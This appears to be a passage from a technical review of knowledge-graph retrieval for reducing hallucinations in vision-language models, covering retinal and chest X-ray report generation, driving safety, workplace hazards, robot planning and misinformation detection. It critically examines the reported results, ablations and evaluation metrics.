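A false statement about a medical image can harm a patient. If a VLM misses a disease, treatment may start too late. Wu and colleagues, who developed the HalluciGuard-eye system, warn that people with advanced diabetic retinopathy can lose their sight permanently without prompt treatment. This disease damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye and affects about 103 million people. A VLM can also invent a finding. *Hallucination Mitigating for Medical Report Generation* (Zhao, Xia and Li, 2026) includes a chest X-ray of a normal-sized heart that a VLM described as mildly enlarged. A wrong referral decision can send a healthy person to an urgent appointment, or send home someone who needs a specialist.

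Most of these errors are faithfulness hallucinations, which makes medicine a hard test for graph retrieval. A medical graph records which signs usually occur together and which treatment suits a diagnosis, but not whether a particular patient's retina is bleeding.

### KG-LLaVA: triples chosen by image similarity

KG-LLaVA writes short explanations of diagnoses from chest X-rays. Hamza, Abdullah and colleagues (2024), in *LLaVA Needs More Knowledge*, built it in four steps:

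1. RadGraph, a program that extracts entities and relations from radiology reports, processes reports from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays. The system keeps only triples with the relation "suggestive of", such as (opacity, suggestive of, pneumonia).

2. MedCLIP, a medical counterpart of CLIP, converts each triple into a vector.

3. For a new X-ray, MedCLIP converts the image into a vector, and the system retrieves the triples with the highest cosine similarity to it.

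4. A fine-tuned LLaVA model receives the X-ray, the predicted diagnosis and the triples, and writes the explanation.

The search matches the image directly to triples, so the system doesn't have to identify the disease first. But this means the retrieved triples are only guesses about what the image shows. If an X-ray of clear lungs happens to resemble one of cloudy lungs, the VLM receives triples that suggest pneumonia.

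Hamza and colleagues also argue that triples protect privacy. A system that retrieves old reports could reveal one patient's details to someone asking about another, even after hospitals remove the names. A triple about opacity and pneumonia could come from thousands of patients, and the store contains no images. The argument is plausible, but they didn't test it by trying to extract private information, and a rare combination of findings might still identify one patient.

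They tested the system on 714 explanations from MIMIC-NLE, a dataset drawn from MIMIC-CXR. The table includes Med-XPT, a smaller model they trained from scratch. BLEU-4 and CIDEr measure how many sequences of up to four words an explanation shares with a reference explanation, and CIDEr gives more weight to rarer sequences.

| Model | Retrieved material | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-LLaVA | None | 7.0 | 60.1 |
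| KG-LLaVA | Written explanations | 6.8 | 58.8 |
| KG-LLaVA | Triples | 7.2 | 62.2 |
| Med-XPT | None | 2.0 | 17.4 |
| Med-XPT | Written explanations | 6.7 | 59.3 |
| Med-XPT | Triples | 7.0 | 62.7 |

Retrieving knowledge-graph triples made little difference to KG-LLaVA. It helped Med-XPT a great deal, but retrieving written explanations helped almost as much, so most of that gain came from retrieval in general.

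KG-LLaVA's lead over earlier systems was clearer in recognising diseases, where its AUC was 83.0, compared with 66.4 for the best of them. AUC is the probability, here as a percentage, that a classifier ranks a random case with a disease above a random case without it. However, KG-LLaVA's classifier uses only the image, so the triples can't explain this lead.

None of these scores measures factual errors in the explanations. Hamza and colleagues scored an explanation only if the system had predicted the disease correctly, which excludes missed diseases and false diagnoses. Word overlap is also a poor measure of truth, because "There is no sign of pneumonia" and "There is a sign of pneumonia" share most of their words but have opposite meanings. Zhao and colleagues add that in medical sentences the word "no" can be too far from the name of the disease for a four-word sequence to contain both.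 Med-XPT had the highest CIDEr score, but in one example that Hamza and colleagues discuss, it described an abnormality in the wrong part of the lung.

### How HalluciGuard-eye works

HalluciGuard-eye, published in October 2026, measures hallucinations directly. It writes reports on photographs of the retina and on OCT scans, which show the retina in cross-section. Its graph contains 47,832 entities and 156,294 triples from clinical guidelines, disease classifications, grading scales and research papers. The entities include parts of the eye, lesions, diseases and treatments, linked by 23 types of relation, such as "located in" and "treated by". If two sources conflict, the most recent applicable guideline takes priority, and a senior expert settles the remaining cases.

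The system uses the graph in three ways.

The retrieval step finds the medical entities in a candidate answer and combines their vectors into one query, giving more weight to lesions and referrals that matter most for sight. It selects every triple with a head or tail whose similarity to the query is above 0.75. It then follows relations for two more hops, keeps the triples that score above 0.6, and writes them out as text.

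**Fusion.** As the VLM writes each token, a gate mixes evidence into its hidden state:

h′ = g ⊙ h + (1 − g) ⊙ MLP(a, e), where g = σ(W[h; a; e] + b)

Here h is the hidden state, a summarises the comparison between image and text, and e represents the triples. MLP is a small neural network, and the model learns W and b in training. The gate g changes with every token, unlike the one in ConvCue. Retrieval starts from the entities in a candidate answer, but fusion needs the triples while the VLM is still writing that answer, and Wu and colleagues do not explain how this works.

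**Reranking.** The VLM writes five candidates, and the system chooses the one with the highest score:

score = log P + 0.3 × alignment + 0.4 × grounding

P is the probability the VLM assigns to the answer. Alignment measures how well the answer matches the image, and grounding measures how closely its claims match the retrieved triples. If alignment and grounding are both between 0 and 1, they can add at most 0.7 to the score, which has the same effect as doubling P. So a candidate that the VLM considers more than about twice as likely as any other always scores highest, regardless of alignment and grounding.

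Grounding also can't show whether a lesion is present. If a candidate mentions a haemorrhage that isn't in the photograph, the query retrieves facts about haemorrhages, and the claim appears well supported. Only the alignment score can detect that error.

### How much of the improvement comes from the graph

Wu and colleagues' main test used 3,512 photographs from EyePACS, a public dataset for grading diabetic retinopathy. The hallucination rate is the share of responses with at least one hallucination. Their main result, a 42.2% reduction, is relative to LLaVA-Med, an older medical VLM with no retrieval. The last column gives the reduction relative to each alternative.

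| System | Hallucination rate | Reduction with full HalluciGuard-eye |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 38.4% | 42% |
| HalluciGuard-eye without the graph | 29.8% | 26% |
| HalluciGuard-eye without factuality training | 28.9% | 23% |
| V-RAG, visual retrieval without a graph | 27.8% | 20% |
| HalluciGuard-eye without the image alignment module | 26.6% | 17% |
| MedRAG, a graph-based rival | 25.6% | 13% |
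| Full HalluciGuard-eye | 22.2% | – |

The second row gives the best estimate of the graph's own effect. Removing the graph raised the rate by 7.6 percentage points, a little less than half of the 16.2-point gap between LLaVA-Med and the full system. Removing the stage that trains the VLM to be factual raised the rate almost as much.

The comparison with MedRAG has a different weakness. MedRAG was designed for electronic health records, and Wu and colleagues didn't fine-tune it or the other rival systems on the test datasets, whereas HalluciGuard-eye had extensive training on eye images. HalluciGuard-eye had no fine-tuning on Messidor-2, yet its lead over MedRAG there was similar to its lead on EyePACS (24.6% against 28.2%). Familiarity with EyePACS alone therefore doesn't explain the lead, but general training on eye disease could.

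HalluciGuard-eye's lead over MedRAG also depends on how it forms its query. With a plain average of the entities' vectors, its hallucination rate on EyePACS was 24.9%, less than one percentage point below MedRAG's. Giving more weight to important entities and taking account of relations lowered the rate to 22.2% and raised the share of critical evidence among the first 20 retrieved items from 78.1% to 87.6%.

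The image alignment module, which doesn't need the graph, helped most with small lesions. These are easy to overlook, and facts about a disease don't make them easier to see. For lesions that cover less than 0.25% of the image, the module raised the F1 score for describing them from 69.8% to 84.7%. For those that cover at least 1%, the score rose only from 86.4% to 92.0%.

### Hops, gaps and false triples

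Wu and colleagues also varied how far the search moves through the graph. They again measured the share of critical evidence found among the first 20 items.

| Hops | Critical evidence found | Hallucination rate | Seconds per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.4% | 24.8% | 1.33 |
| 1 | 82.0% | 22.9% | 1.39 |
| 2 | 87.6% | 22.2% | 1.47 |
| 3 | 89.1% | 22.8% | 1.66 |
| 4 | 89.8% | 23.6% | 1.94 |

A third and fourth hop find slightly more evidence but add irrelevant facts, and hallucinations increase again. The first row shows that the hallucination rate was 24.8% when the system followed no links, compared with 29.8% without the graph. About two-thirds of the graph's benefit therefore came from triples that matched the query directly, and the rest from moving between entities. The tests of mKG-RAG on encyclopedic questions showed a similar pattern.

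Changing the two similarity thresholds mattered less. Across 15 combinations, the hallucination rate stayed between 22.2% and 23.7%.

Missing facts raised the rate more. When Wu and colleagues removed some of the critical relations, it rose from 22.2% with the whole graph to 22.8% with 90% of those relations left, 24.6% with 75% and 28.9% with half, which is close to the rate without any graph.

Another test masked every relation of rare or recently introduced entities. The hallucination rate rose to 32.1%, above the 29.8% for the version without a graph. This may be because the search returns facts about a common disease when it can't find the rare one, and the VLM then uses them in its answer. The way the test counts hallucinations may also contribute. An incomplete graph could therefore be worse than none for patients with rare diseases.

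False triples are a separate problem. In a check of 3,000 triples, reviewers found support for 92.7% overall and for 91.1% of causal relations, the lowest rate of any relation type. If the sample is representative, about 11,400 triples in the full graph lack support. Wu and colleagues didn't deliberately add false triples to test their effect on the reports, so the harm from these errors is unknown.

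### Tests with patients and ophthalmologists

Wu and colleagues then analysed images of 928 eyes from 512 patients, collected at one centre over four years. They fixed the model, the graph and all the settings before they finalised the correct diagnoses, so they could not adjust the system to fit those diagnoses.

They also separately counted serious hallucinations, defined as unsupported statements that could plausibly delay a referral or lead to unnecessary urgent care. Sensitivity is the share of eyes needing referral that the system identified, and specificity is the share of eyes not needing referral that it cleared.

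| Measure | HalluciGuard-eye | MedRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with a serious hallucination | 8.5% | 14.4% |
| Responses with any hallucination | 23.5% | 27.8% |
| Sensitivity | 88.9% | 85.0% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.1% |

About a third of the eyes needed a referral. HalluciGuard-eye missed about 35 of these, and MedRAG missed about 47. HalluciGuard-eye also wrongly flagged about 57 of the other eyes, compared with about 73 for MedRAG. The reduction in serious hallucinations is large enough to matter, but roughly one response in twelve still contained one. The system's sensitivity fell from 91.7% on high-quality images to 84.1% on low-quality ones.

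In a further experiment, 24 ophthalmologists decided whether to refer patients in 480 cases, with and without the system's help.

| Measure | Without help | With HalluciGuard-eye |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 86.9% | 92.7% |
| Specificity | 88.2% | 91.0% |
| Serious decision errors | 11.5% | 6.9% |
| Median reading time | 52 seconds | 42 seconds |

This is the most practical result, because in a clinic a doctor would normally check the report. The doctors became faster and more accurate, so they apparently rejected many of the system's errors. But these were prepared cases, and the experiment didn't measure patient outcomes.

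Neither test shows how much the knowledge graph itself helped. MedRAG also uses a graph, and the ophthalmologists did not have a version of HalluciGuard-eye without a graph to compare it with. Another VLM well trained on eye images might have helped them as much.

### What HalluciGuard-eye counts as a hallucination

The hallucination rates use an unusual definition, under which a claim counts as a hallucination only if its alignment score with the image is below 0.50 and no path in the system's own graph supports it with a grounding score of at least 0.60. A claim that the image contradicts, such as a haemorrhage reported in a healthy eye, is therefore not counted if the graph supports it.

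HalluciGuard-eye also has an advantage under this rule because it chooses between candidate answers partly by alignment and grounding, the same two qualities the rule is based on. Its training also rewards a high score on Wu and colleagues' factuality measure, which depends partly on whether the graph connects a recommended treatment to the diagnosis. Rival systems didn't train or choose answers this way. The measurement is partly circular, as in Hossain's caption experiment.

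The rule makes the tests with missing facts harder to interpret too. Wu and colleagues don't explain whether they also removed those facts from the graph used to judge the answers. If they did, some true claims were counted as hallucinations only because the graph no longer supported them. That could account for part of the rise to 32.1% with rare entities masked, and part of the rise to 29.8% without the graph.

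Other results don't rely on the graph to judge the system's output. When the graph was removed, the AUC for grading diabetic retinopathy fell from 95.1 to 91.7. This is better evidence that the graph helps, because the score compares the output with existing diagnoses. In 1,500 reports that the researchers compared with experts' annotations, HalluciGuard-eye gave the right location for 89.2% of lesions, compared with 81.0% for MedRAG. For severity, the figures were 86.7% and 78.2%.

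Five ophthalmologists also rated 200 responses from each of four systems. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave HalluciGuard-eye 4.26 for accuracy, MedRAG 3.72 and LLaVA-Med 2.84. These ratings support the main test's ranking of the systems. The ophthalmologists also judged whether each response contained an unsupported claim, which could have provided a hallucination rate independent of the graph. But Wu and colleagues report only how well the ophthalmologists agreed on those judgments, not how many hallucinations they found.

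Outside researchers can't easily check the patient results, because privacy rules prevent Wu and colleagues from publishing the data. Others can request access, subject to ethical approval. Wu and colleagues describe several analyses as both "reviewer-requested" and "prespecified", including the tests of hops and missing facts and the experiment with ophthalmologists. Prespecifying an analysis normally means planning it before the results are known, so that researchers can't choose the version that looks best. Reviewers make requests after reading a manuscript, so a plan made in response offers less protection against this.

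### A medical graph that lowered scores

Retrieval from MedMKG, by contrast, lowered scores when Wang and colleagues tried it on existing medical questions from the VQA-RAD and SLAKE datasets. Retrievers that used images did better than text-only ones, but still worse than no retrieval.

One of the two causes that Wang and colleagues suggest, missing facts, is plausible because MedMKG covers chest X-rays, while both question sets also include scans of other parts of the body, such as the head and abdomen. Many of the questions also ask what is visible, such as which organ a scan shows, and general medical facts can't answer them. The other cause, distraction by irrelevant triples, fits the low recall for X-ray questions in MKG-RAG-Bench.

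The size of the harm is less certain, because Wang and colleagues measured it with BLEU. If the correct answer is "left lung", only two of the seven words in "The opacity is in the left lung" match, while half of the words in the wrong answer "right lung" do. BLEU could therefore fall if retrieved triples led the VLMs to write longer answers, even if those answers were just as accurate. Wang and colleagues didn't report a separate measure of correctness for this test.

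HalluciGuard-eye's better results may be compatible with these weaker ones. Its graph covers one organ, its VLM was trained to use retrieved evidence, and it searches with medical terms from a draft answer instead of trying to match an X-ray to a triple. The comparison suggests that a medical graph needs to fit the task closely, so success with one kind of scan is limited evidence about others.

### Graphs and documents for chest X-ray reports

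To evaluate systems that write full chest X-ray reports, researchers often use the clinical F1 score, which is a better measure than word overlap. A program labels the diseases in the generated report and in the radiologist's report, then compares the labels. Precision is the share of the system's findings that the radiologist also reported, and recall is the share of the radiologist's findings that the system included. The F1 score combines the two, so both invented and missed diseases lower it.

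Raghaw, Dar and colleagues (2026), in *CliQ-RRG*, used this measure to test a graph. Their system first predicts diseases from the X-ray and any earlier scans, and drafts a report. It then searches a graph built from about 5,000 medical documents, scoring each entity v as

S(v) = α × similarity(draft, v) + (1 − α) × D(v)

D(v) is 1 if the system has predicted the disease linked to v with enough confidence, and 0 otherwise. The weight α balances the wording of the draft against the predicted diseases. The system follows relations for up to two hops from the ten best entities and adds the resulting paths to the draft. Finally, a language model turns the text into a short summary and questions with yes-or-no answers.

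The next table compares CliQ-RRG with two systems that retrieve text. All the tests used MIMIC-CXR, but the dataset versions and scoring methods differ, so the results are best compared within each row.

| System | Retrieved material | Clinical F1, without → with | BLEU-4, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliQ-RRG | Paths from a graph | 0.553 → 0.610 | 0.247 → 0.283 |
| KERM | Sentences stating medical findings | 0.282 → 0.415 | 0.101 → 0.109 |
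| AR-RRG | A past report and descriptive phrases | 0.543 → 0.526 | 0.036 → 0.078 |

Adding the graph raised CliQ-RRG's precision from 54.2% to 60.1% and its recall from 56.5% to 62.1%, so the system invented and missed fewer diseases. The graph gave a similar gain, from 0.526 to 0.577, in a version that didn't use earlier scans. About four in ten of the full system's findings still disagreed with the radiologist's report.

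Two hops again worked best, with an F1 score of 0.610, compared with 0.589 for one hop and 0.595 for three. The choice of starting entities also matters, but its exact effect is unclear because Raghaw and colleagues give two different scores, 0.548 and 0.591, for a version without the step that selects them. If the lower score is right, a graph search that starts from the wrong entities is no better than using no graph.

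Retrieved text can help just as much as a knowledge graph. KERM, Zhao and colleagues' system, searches 100,000 sentences from radiology datasets and selects the ten that best match the X-ray. It then keeps the five that best fit the patient's symptoms and medical history. Adding these sentences raised KERM's F1 score by more than the graph raised CliQ-RRG's, though KERM started from a much lower score and had more room to improve. BLEU-4 barely changed, so measuring only word overlap would have missed most of the benefit.

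*AR-RRG* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) detects lesions, then retrieves one similar report as a template, along with phrases that describe similar lesions. BLEU-4 more than doubled but the clinical F1 score fell, so the generated reports sounded more like a radiologist's but were less accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retrieved text influenced the style of the reports at the expense of clinical consistency.

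The system recovered the loss by finding the ten past X-rays most like the new one and adding any disease that more than six of those patients had. This raised the average F1 score from 0.526 to 0.582, even though it added 625 false findings along with 1,087 correct ones. For consolidation, a sign that fluid or other material has filled part of the lung, it added 11 correct findings and 33 false ones.

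*Enhanced vision language framework for medical report generation using agent-based retrieval* (Saji, Shamsudeen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a similar risk. An older model, R2Gen, drafts a report, and a language model, Zephyr 7B, rewrites it using retrieved reports from other patients. Zephyr doesn't receive the X-ray, so it can't check whether a finding from another patient also applies to this one. The rewritten reports matched the reference wording better than R2Gen's, but Saji and colleagues caution that this isn't direct evidence of clinical correctness.

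Raghaw and colleagues also asked a senior radiologist to check 500 of CliQ-RRG's question-and-answer pairs against the original reports. The radiologist judged two (0.4%) to be hallucinated. This rate isn't comparable with HalluciGuard-eye's, because it applies to single answers instead of whole reports. If each report had 20 such answers and errors were independent, about 8% of reports would contain at least one hallucination.

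Raghaw and colleagues also used a narrow category of hallucination. They counted another 31 pairs as "clinically acceptable" and therefore reliable, but six of those had a missing finding and one put a finding on the wrong side of the body, which could lead a doctor to examine or treat the wrong lung. The radiologist didn't review answers from a version without the graph, so the low rate doesn't show how many errors the graph prevented.

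## Evidence from driving, workplaces and misinformation

Outside medicine, the most detailed tests of knowledge graphs concern driving. Most measure correct answers, broken traffic rules or predicted collisions rather than hallucinations. They also use recorded or simulated scenes, so they can't show whether a graph prevents accidents on real roads.

### Questions about traffic safety

*SafeDriveRAG* (Ye, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested graph retrieval on 228,000 questions about accident videos, photographs of rare hazards and general traffic safety. Language models wrote many of the questions, and ten people with driving experience reviewed the doubtful answers.

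The graph comes from traffic laws, driving guides and accident manuals, and contains entities, images and passages of text. A VLM picks keywords from the question. The system finds matching entities, follows their relations outward and keeps the five best entities. It then scores each passage c linked to them against the question q:

S(c) = α × Σ [s(q, v) × λᵏ] + (1 − α) × s(q, c)

Here s is similarity, v is a candidate entity and k is the number of hops to reach it. If λ is 0.5, an entity two hops away counts a quarter as much as an equally similar starting entity. The weight α balances the entities against the passage's own wording. The VLM receives the three best passages with the entities and their images.

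The overall score in the table combines accuracy on multiple-choice questions with the similarity of written answers to reference answers. The last column covers only questions with several correct options, where a model has to select all of them.

| VLM | Overall score, without → with graph | Questions with several right options |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 44.9 → 57.4 | 46.2% → 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.1 → 60.2 | 58.7% → 58.2% |
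| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 20.6 → 29.5 | 13.2% → 10.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 48.3 → 57.2 | 38.3% → 42.5% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 43.2 → 51.6 | 48.2% → 45.2% |

Every model's overall score rose, but three of the five did worse on questions with several right options. The average gain was 14.6 points on general traffic safety, 8.8 on rare hazards and 4.7 on accidents. That order makes sense if retrieval mainly supplies rules, since questions about an accident depend more on what the video shows. Another explanation, from Ye and colleagues, is that a video takes up so much of a small model's input that some of the material gets cut off.

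In an ablation on a tenth of the general safety questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 60.2 with document RAG and 62.1 with the graph. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from retrieval in general, as it did on encyclopedic questions. The graph search also took 19 times as long as document RAG, a serious drawback in a moving car.

### Relevant rules that don't apply

A traffic rule can resemble a scene without applying to it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval Relevance*, describe a system that checks a rule's conditions before the VLM receives it:

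1. Tracking software supplies facts about the scene, such as the position and speed of each vehicle over several frames.

2. A logic program applies 177 if-then rules to these facts. A rule takes effect only if all its conditions hold together for the same objects. Each conclusion becomes a new fact, and the program continues until it can derive nothing more. Of the 177 rules, 39 conclude that one road user poses a risk to another.

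3. The VLM receives the derived events and risks, plain descriptions of the rules behind them, and the camera images. Its decision guides a second model, which plans the car's path.

In one scene, a vehicle ahead brakes suddenly for a pedestrian who is hidden from the camera. The program finds no visible reason for the braking and infers that something unseen may be crossing, and the VLM then brakes hard. With ordinary retrieval, the VLM instead receives several rules about pedestrians, including a sound general rule about a person lying in front of a vehicle. Its explanation falsely places such a person in the scene, apparently because of that rule, and it brakes gently.

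Liu and colleagues then changed only the supplied information, keeping the images, the VLM and the planner the same. They tested two retrievers. One matches keywords and moves to neighbouring rules in a graph, while the other searches the same rules as text. A higher collision score means that the planned path causes fewer collisions that would be the car's fault.

| Information supplied | Collision score | Planning score |
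|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 61.6 |
| 5 rules from graph search | 86.9 | 62.0 |
| 16 rules from graph search | 87.5 | 62.9 |
| 5 rules from text search | 87.3 | 62.5 |
| 16 rules from text search | 87.1 | 62.5 |
| Descriptions of the rules that apply | 89.1 | 62.7 |
| Derived events and risks | 89.2 | 63.2 |
| Derived events and risks, with descriptions | 90.3 | 64.2 |

The planning score is

NC × DA × (0.3 × EP + 0.2 × CF + 0.5 × HL)

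NC is the collision score, and DA measures whether the car stays in the drivable area. EP, CF and HL measure progress, comfort and resemblance to human driving. NC multiplies all the other scores, so smooth driving can't make up for a crash.

Searching the graph and searching the text gave nearly the same results, and neither was much better than supplying no rules. On average, at most 13% of the risk rules they retrieved applied to the scene. Checking the conditions helped more, so the benefit came from the logic and not from retrieving part of a graph, but it was still modest. The 2.8-point lead in collision score over the best retriever equals about 11 of the 387 test scenes, and the planned paths were slightly less like the human driver's.

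The method also depends on the tracking software. If the software misses the braking vehicle, the rule about hidden pedestrians never takes effect. The system can warn only of the 27 types of risk that its rules cover.

*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies a similar check to traffic laws without using a knowledge graph. Each law has tags for the conditions under which it applies, and each scene has its own tags. The system retrieves a law only if the scene has all of the law's tags, so a law tagged "urban road" and "rain" would not reach the model on a dry day.

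### Logical rules and past scenes in SafeAuto

*SafeAuto* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also works without a knowledge graph. It combines a fine-tuned VLM with a store of past driving scenes and a set of traffic rules based on the California Driver Handbook. The system retrieves the one or two most similar scenes and uses the rules to check the VLM's proposed action.

The rules form a Markov logic network, in which each rule f has a weight w_f. For a possible combination of facts and actions X, the probability is

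P(X) = (1/Z) × exp(Σ w_f × n_f(X))

where n_f(X) counts the cases in which X satisfies the rule, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the VLM proposes accelerating at a red light. To use invented weights, let the rule "do not accelerate at a red light" have a weight of 3 and the rule "do what the VLM proposes" a weight of 1. If stopping is the only alternative, its probability is e³ / (e³ + e¹), or 88%. The system then tells the VLM that the car should stop and asks for a new answer.

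The tests used two datasets of recorded driving, BDD-X and DriveLM. The second row of results adds a training method that penalizes a predicted speed less the closer it is to the true speed.

| Version | BDD-X: right actions | BDD-X: actions that break a rule | DriveLM: right actions | DriveLM: actions that break a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned VLM | 61.8% | 11.6% | 60.6% | 1.03% |
| With better training on numbers | 61.9% | 8.4% | 63.2% | 1.46% |
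| With past scenes as well | 91.0% | 5.9% | 74.0% | 1.03% |
| With past scenes and logical rules | 92.2% | 4.5% | 74.6% | 0.75% |

Retrieving past scenes produced most of the gain in accuracy, but only when the search used a list of detected signs, traffic lights and the car's recent movements. Without that list, retrieval lowered accuracy on BDD-X to about 60%. The recent movements may explain much of the gain, because a car that has just been slowing down is probably still slowing down.

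The logical rules added little accuracy once the system had past scenes. They reduced rule-breaking, but some reduction is almost inevitable when a program replaces actions that conflict with traffic rules. On DriveLM, the final drop from 1.03% to 0.75% is about two of 685 test conversations.

Developers can also apply traffic rules during training. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (2026) turns parts of the UK Highway Code into logic and rewards a driving model for complying with them. The model's compliance and the accuracy of its actions both improved. As with SafeAuto, this result supports using explicit rules but is not evidence for retrieval from a graph.

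### Predicting what other road users will do

Manzour Hussien, Melo and colleagues (2024), in *RAG-based Explainable Prediction of Road Users Behaviors for Automated Driving*, do use a knowledge graph, but it stores past observations instead of traffic rules. One triple might record that a certain vehicle was accelerating to the left. The system converts the graph into vectors and uses them to estimate how often each observation e accompanies each manoeuvre h, such as a left lane change. It then applies Bayes' rule:

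P(h | e₁ … eₙ) = P(h) × P(e₁ | h) × … × P(eₙ | h) / P(e₁ … eₙ)

The manoeuvre with the highest probability becomes the prediction. GPT-4 then receives the prediction and similar past cases, and writes an explanation. The graph can improve the prediction, but GPT-4 has no part in making it. The paper gives examples of the explanations but does not score them, so it offers no evidence about hallucinations.

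On recorded motorway traffic, the system's F1 score three seconds before a lane change was 93.6%, compared with 91.8% for a decision tree, a much simpler method. At four seconds, the scores were 66.5% and 59.6%.

The results for pedestrians are less convincing. On PSI, a set of street videos, the best version of the graph system predicted who would cross the road with an F1 score of 0.84 and an accuracy of 72%. A rival system had a lower F1 score, 0.66, but a higher accuracy, 76%. The graph system's precision and recall imply that about three-quarters of the test cases were crossings. A program that always predicted "will cross" would have an F1 score of about 0.86 and an accuracy of about 75%, both better than the graph system's. On JAAD, another set of videos, the graph system's F1 score of 0.87 was clearly higher than such a program would get.

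*Explainable Lane Change Prediction for Near-Crash Scenarios Using Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Manzour, Ballardini and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to sudden lane changes, using 50 crashes and near-crashes recreated in a driving simulator. Predictions over the four seconds before the lane change had an F1 score of 91.5%, but only 50.7% when the training data contained no dangerous manoeuvres.

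Manzour and colleagues also connected the predictor to a simulated car. With the predictor, the car slowed down early and avoided a vehicle that suddenly moved into its lane, which it had hit when driving without the predictor. Of these driving studies, this one comes closest to measuring harm avoided, but it describes individual scenarios and gives no collision rate. It also compares the predictor only with having no predictor, so a predictor without a graph might have prevented the same crashes.

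### Hazards on building sites and in laboratories

Recognising workplace hazards is still difficult for VLMs. *SafeBuild-Bench* (Zhong and Xiong, 2026) tested models on 3,314 tasks based on photographs of building sites, such as spotting a worker near an unguarded scaffold edge. The best overall score was about 60. The project used a graph to choose varied test images but didn't give the models any facts from it.

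Roy-Chowdhury and Song (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models*, tested how well seven models identified laboratory hazards. The models did well when given a written scene graph, but much less well when given only an image of the same scene. This suggests that they often miss hazards because they fail to detect dangerous arrangements in the image, rather than because they lack safety knowledge. If so, a graph of safety regulations would not solve the main problem, but a better description of the scene would help.

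However, an image generator had produced the 1,207 images from the scene graphs. These graphs were therefore far more reliable than graphs that software extracts from real photographs, because extraction can miss the object that makes a scene dangerous.

Safety regulations don't always need a graph, either. *Using Vision Language Models for Safety Hazard Identification in Construction* (2025) describes a system that writes the relevant guidelines into the prompt. Its developers tested it on 1,100 photographs of building sites. Other systems give VLMs an ontology, a formal scheme of concepts and relations, and *Automated Hazard Detection in Construction Sites Using Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2025) cites one for monitoring building sites. None of these tests gave the same VLM the same regulations both as plain text and as triples, so they don't show how much the graph itself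 helps.

Graphs can also be used to grade answers. *SafeSceneReason* (2026) uses scene graphs that link each worker to the protective equipment that person is wearing, and a program applies safety rules to produce the reference answers. These answers do not depend on a language model's opinion of what is safe, but they are wrong if the labels or the rules are wrong.

### Faults in machines

For maintenance, a useful graph would link each symptom to its possible causes and repairs. Manufacturers often publish this information as diagrams, which are hard for VLMs to convert into a graph. *Procedural Knowledge Extraction from Industrial Troubleshooting Guides Using Vision Language Models* (2026) tested two open models on one manufacturer's Dutch-language guides. Their F1 scores were between 0.24 and 0.34 for entities and below 0.11 for relations. One model, Qwen2-VL-7B, got stuck repeating itself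 on 40% of the documents. Larger models may do much better, but a graph with so few correct relations couldn't reliably lead a technician from a symptom to its cause.

*Global Logic and Local Search* (2026) uses a graph for visual inspection that links each part of a product to its normal appearance and to possible defects. The graph organises the inspection, but GPT-5 proposes the defects, so the graph isn't independent evidence.

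Other industrial systems use different kinds of knowledge. *ADSeeker* (2025) retrieves documents about defects that resemble the image. *IstGPT* (2026) uses a graph of how sensors depend on one another to look for faults in their readings. Adding text and images about the equipment raised its F1 score by about 10% on average. That result supports giving models background knowledge, but the graph contains no facts that a VLM could use to check a statement.

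### Robots that check an action first

A robot can check an action against a graph before carrying it out. *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a system whose graph records objects the robot has seen and the relations between them. A VLM proposes an action, and a language model checks the whole graph for hazards, including places no longer in view. If it finds one, it describes the danger and the VLM proposes a different action. For example, if the robot saw a lit burner a minute ago, the check could catch the danger of putting a towel on that stove. But the graph may be out of date if the burner was switched on after the robot last saw it.

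This graph stores observations, so the judgment that a towel on a lit burner is dangerous still comes from the language model. *GARV* (2026) makes the judgment with a formal check instead. It breaks a planned action into a sequence of events on a graph, then either certifies that the sequence meets the safety rules or produces a counterexample. The certificate doesn't cover a doorway or a person missing from the program's model of the world. *GARV* leaves physical execution to later work, so it provides no evidence that the check prevents injuries or damage.

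Safety knowledge doesn't have to come from a graph in this field either. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025) describes SafeMind, which retrieves safety knowledge and checks the task, the plan and each action separately. These checks could help regardless of how the system stores its knowledge.

### Claims that combine an image and text

Misinformation often pairs a real photograph with a false caption. Suppose a post shows Lalbagh Fort under water and claims the picture is of floods in Delhi this morning. A knowledge graph can show that the fort is in Dhaka, which refutes the claimed location. It can't show whether Dhaka flooded this morning unless someone has already added the event.

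*KGAlign* (2025) identifies two weaknesses in earlier misinformation detectors that use knowledge graphs. These detectors retrieve too many irrelevant entities, which can lead to wrong verdicts, and their fixed entity vectors adapt poorly to new false stories. *KGAlign* addresses the first problem by keeping only entities that fit the claim's meaning.

Searching the web is a more natural way to check recent events. *MERIT* (Shopnil, Duwal and colleagues, 2025) combines a web search with checks for image manipulation and for mismatches between image and text. On MMFakeBench, a set of true and false posts, it reached an F1 score of 81.7% with GPT-4o-mini, while the best earlier system scored 74.0% with GPT-4V. When both systems used the same model, MERIT caught 6.1 percentage points more of the misinformation. Removing any one check mainly hurt detection of the kind of falsehood it was designed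 for. These results measure how well MERIT classifies posts, not whether its explanations are true, and MERIT does not use a knowledge graph.

The web may not yet have reliable reports of a new event, so the system in *Multimodal Misinformation Detection using Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) can label a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The third label is even more important for a graph-based checker, because new events take longer to reach a graph. Researchers could measure the effect of this delay by testing one checker on claims about events from before and after the graph's last update, and counting how often it wrongly rejects true claims about the newer events.
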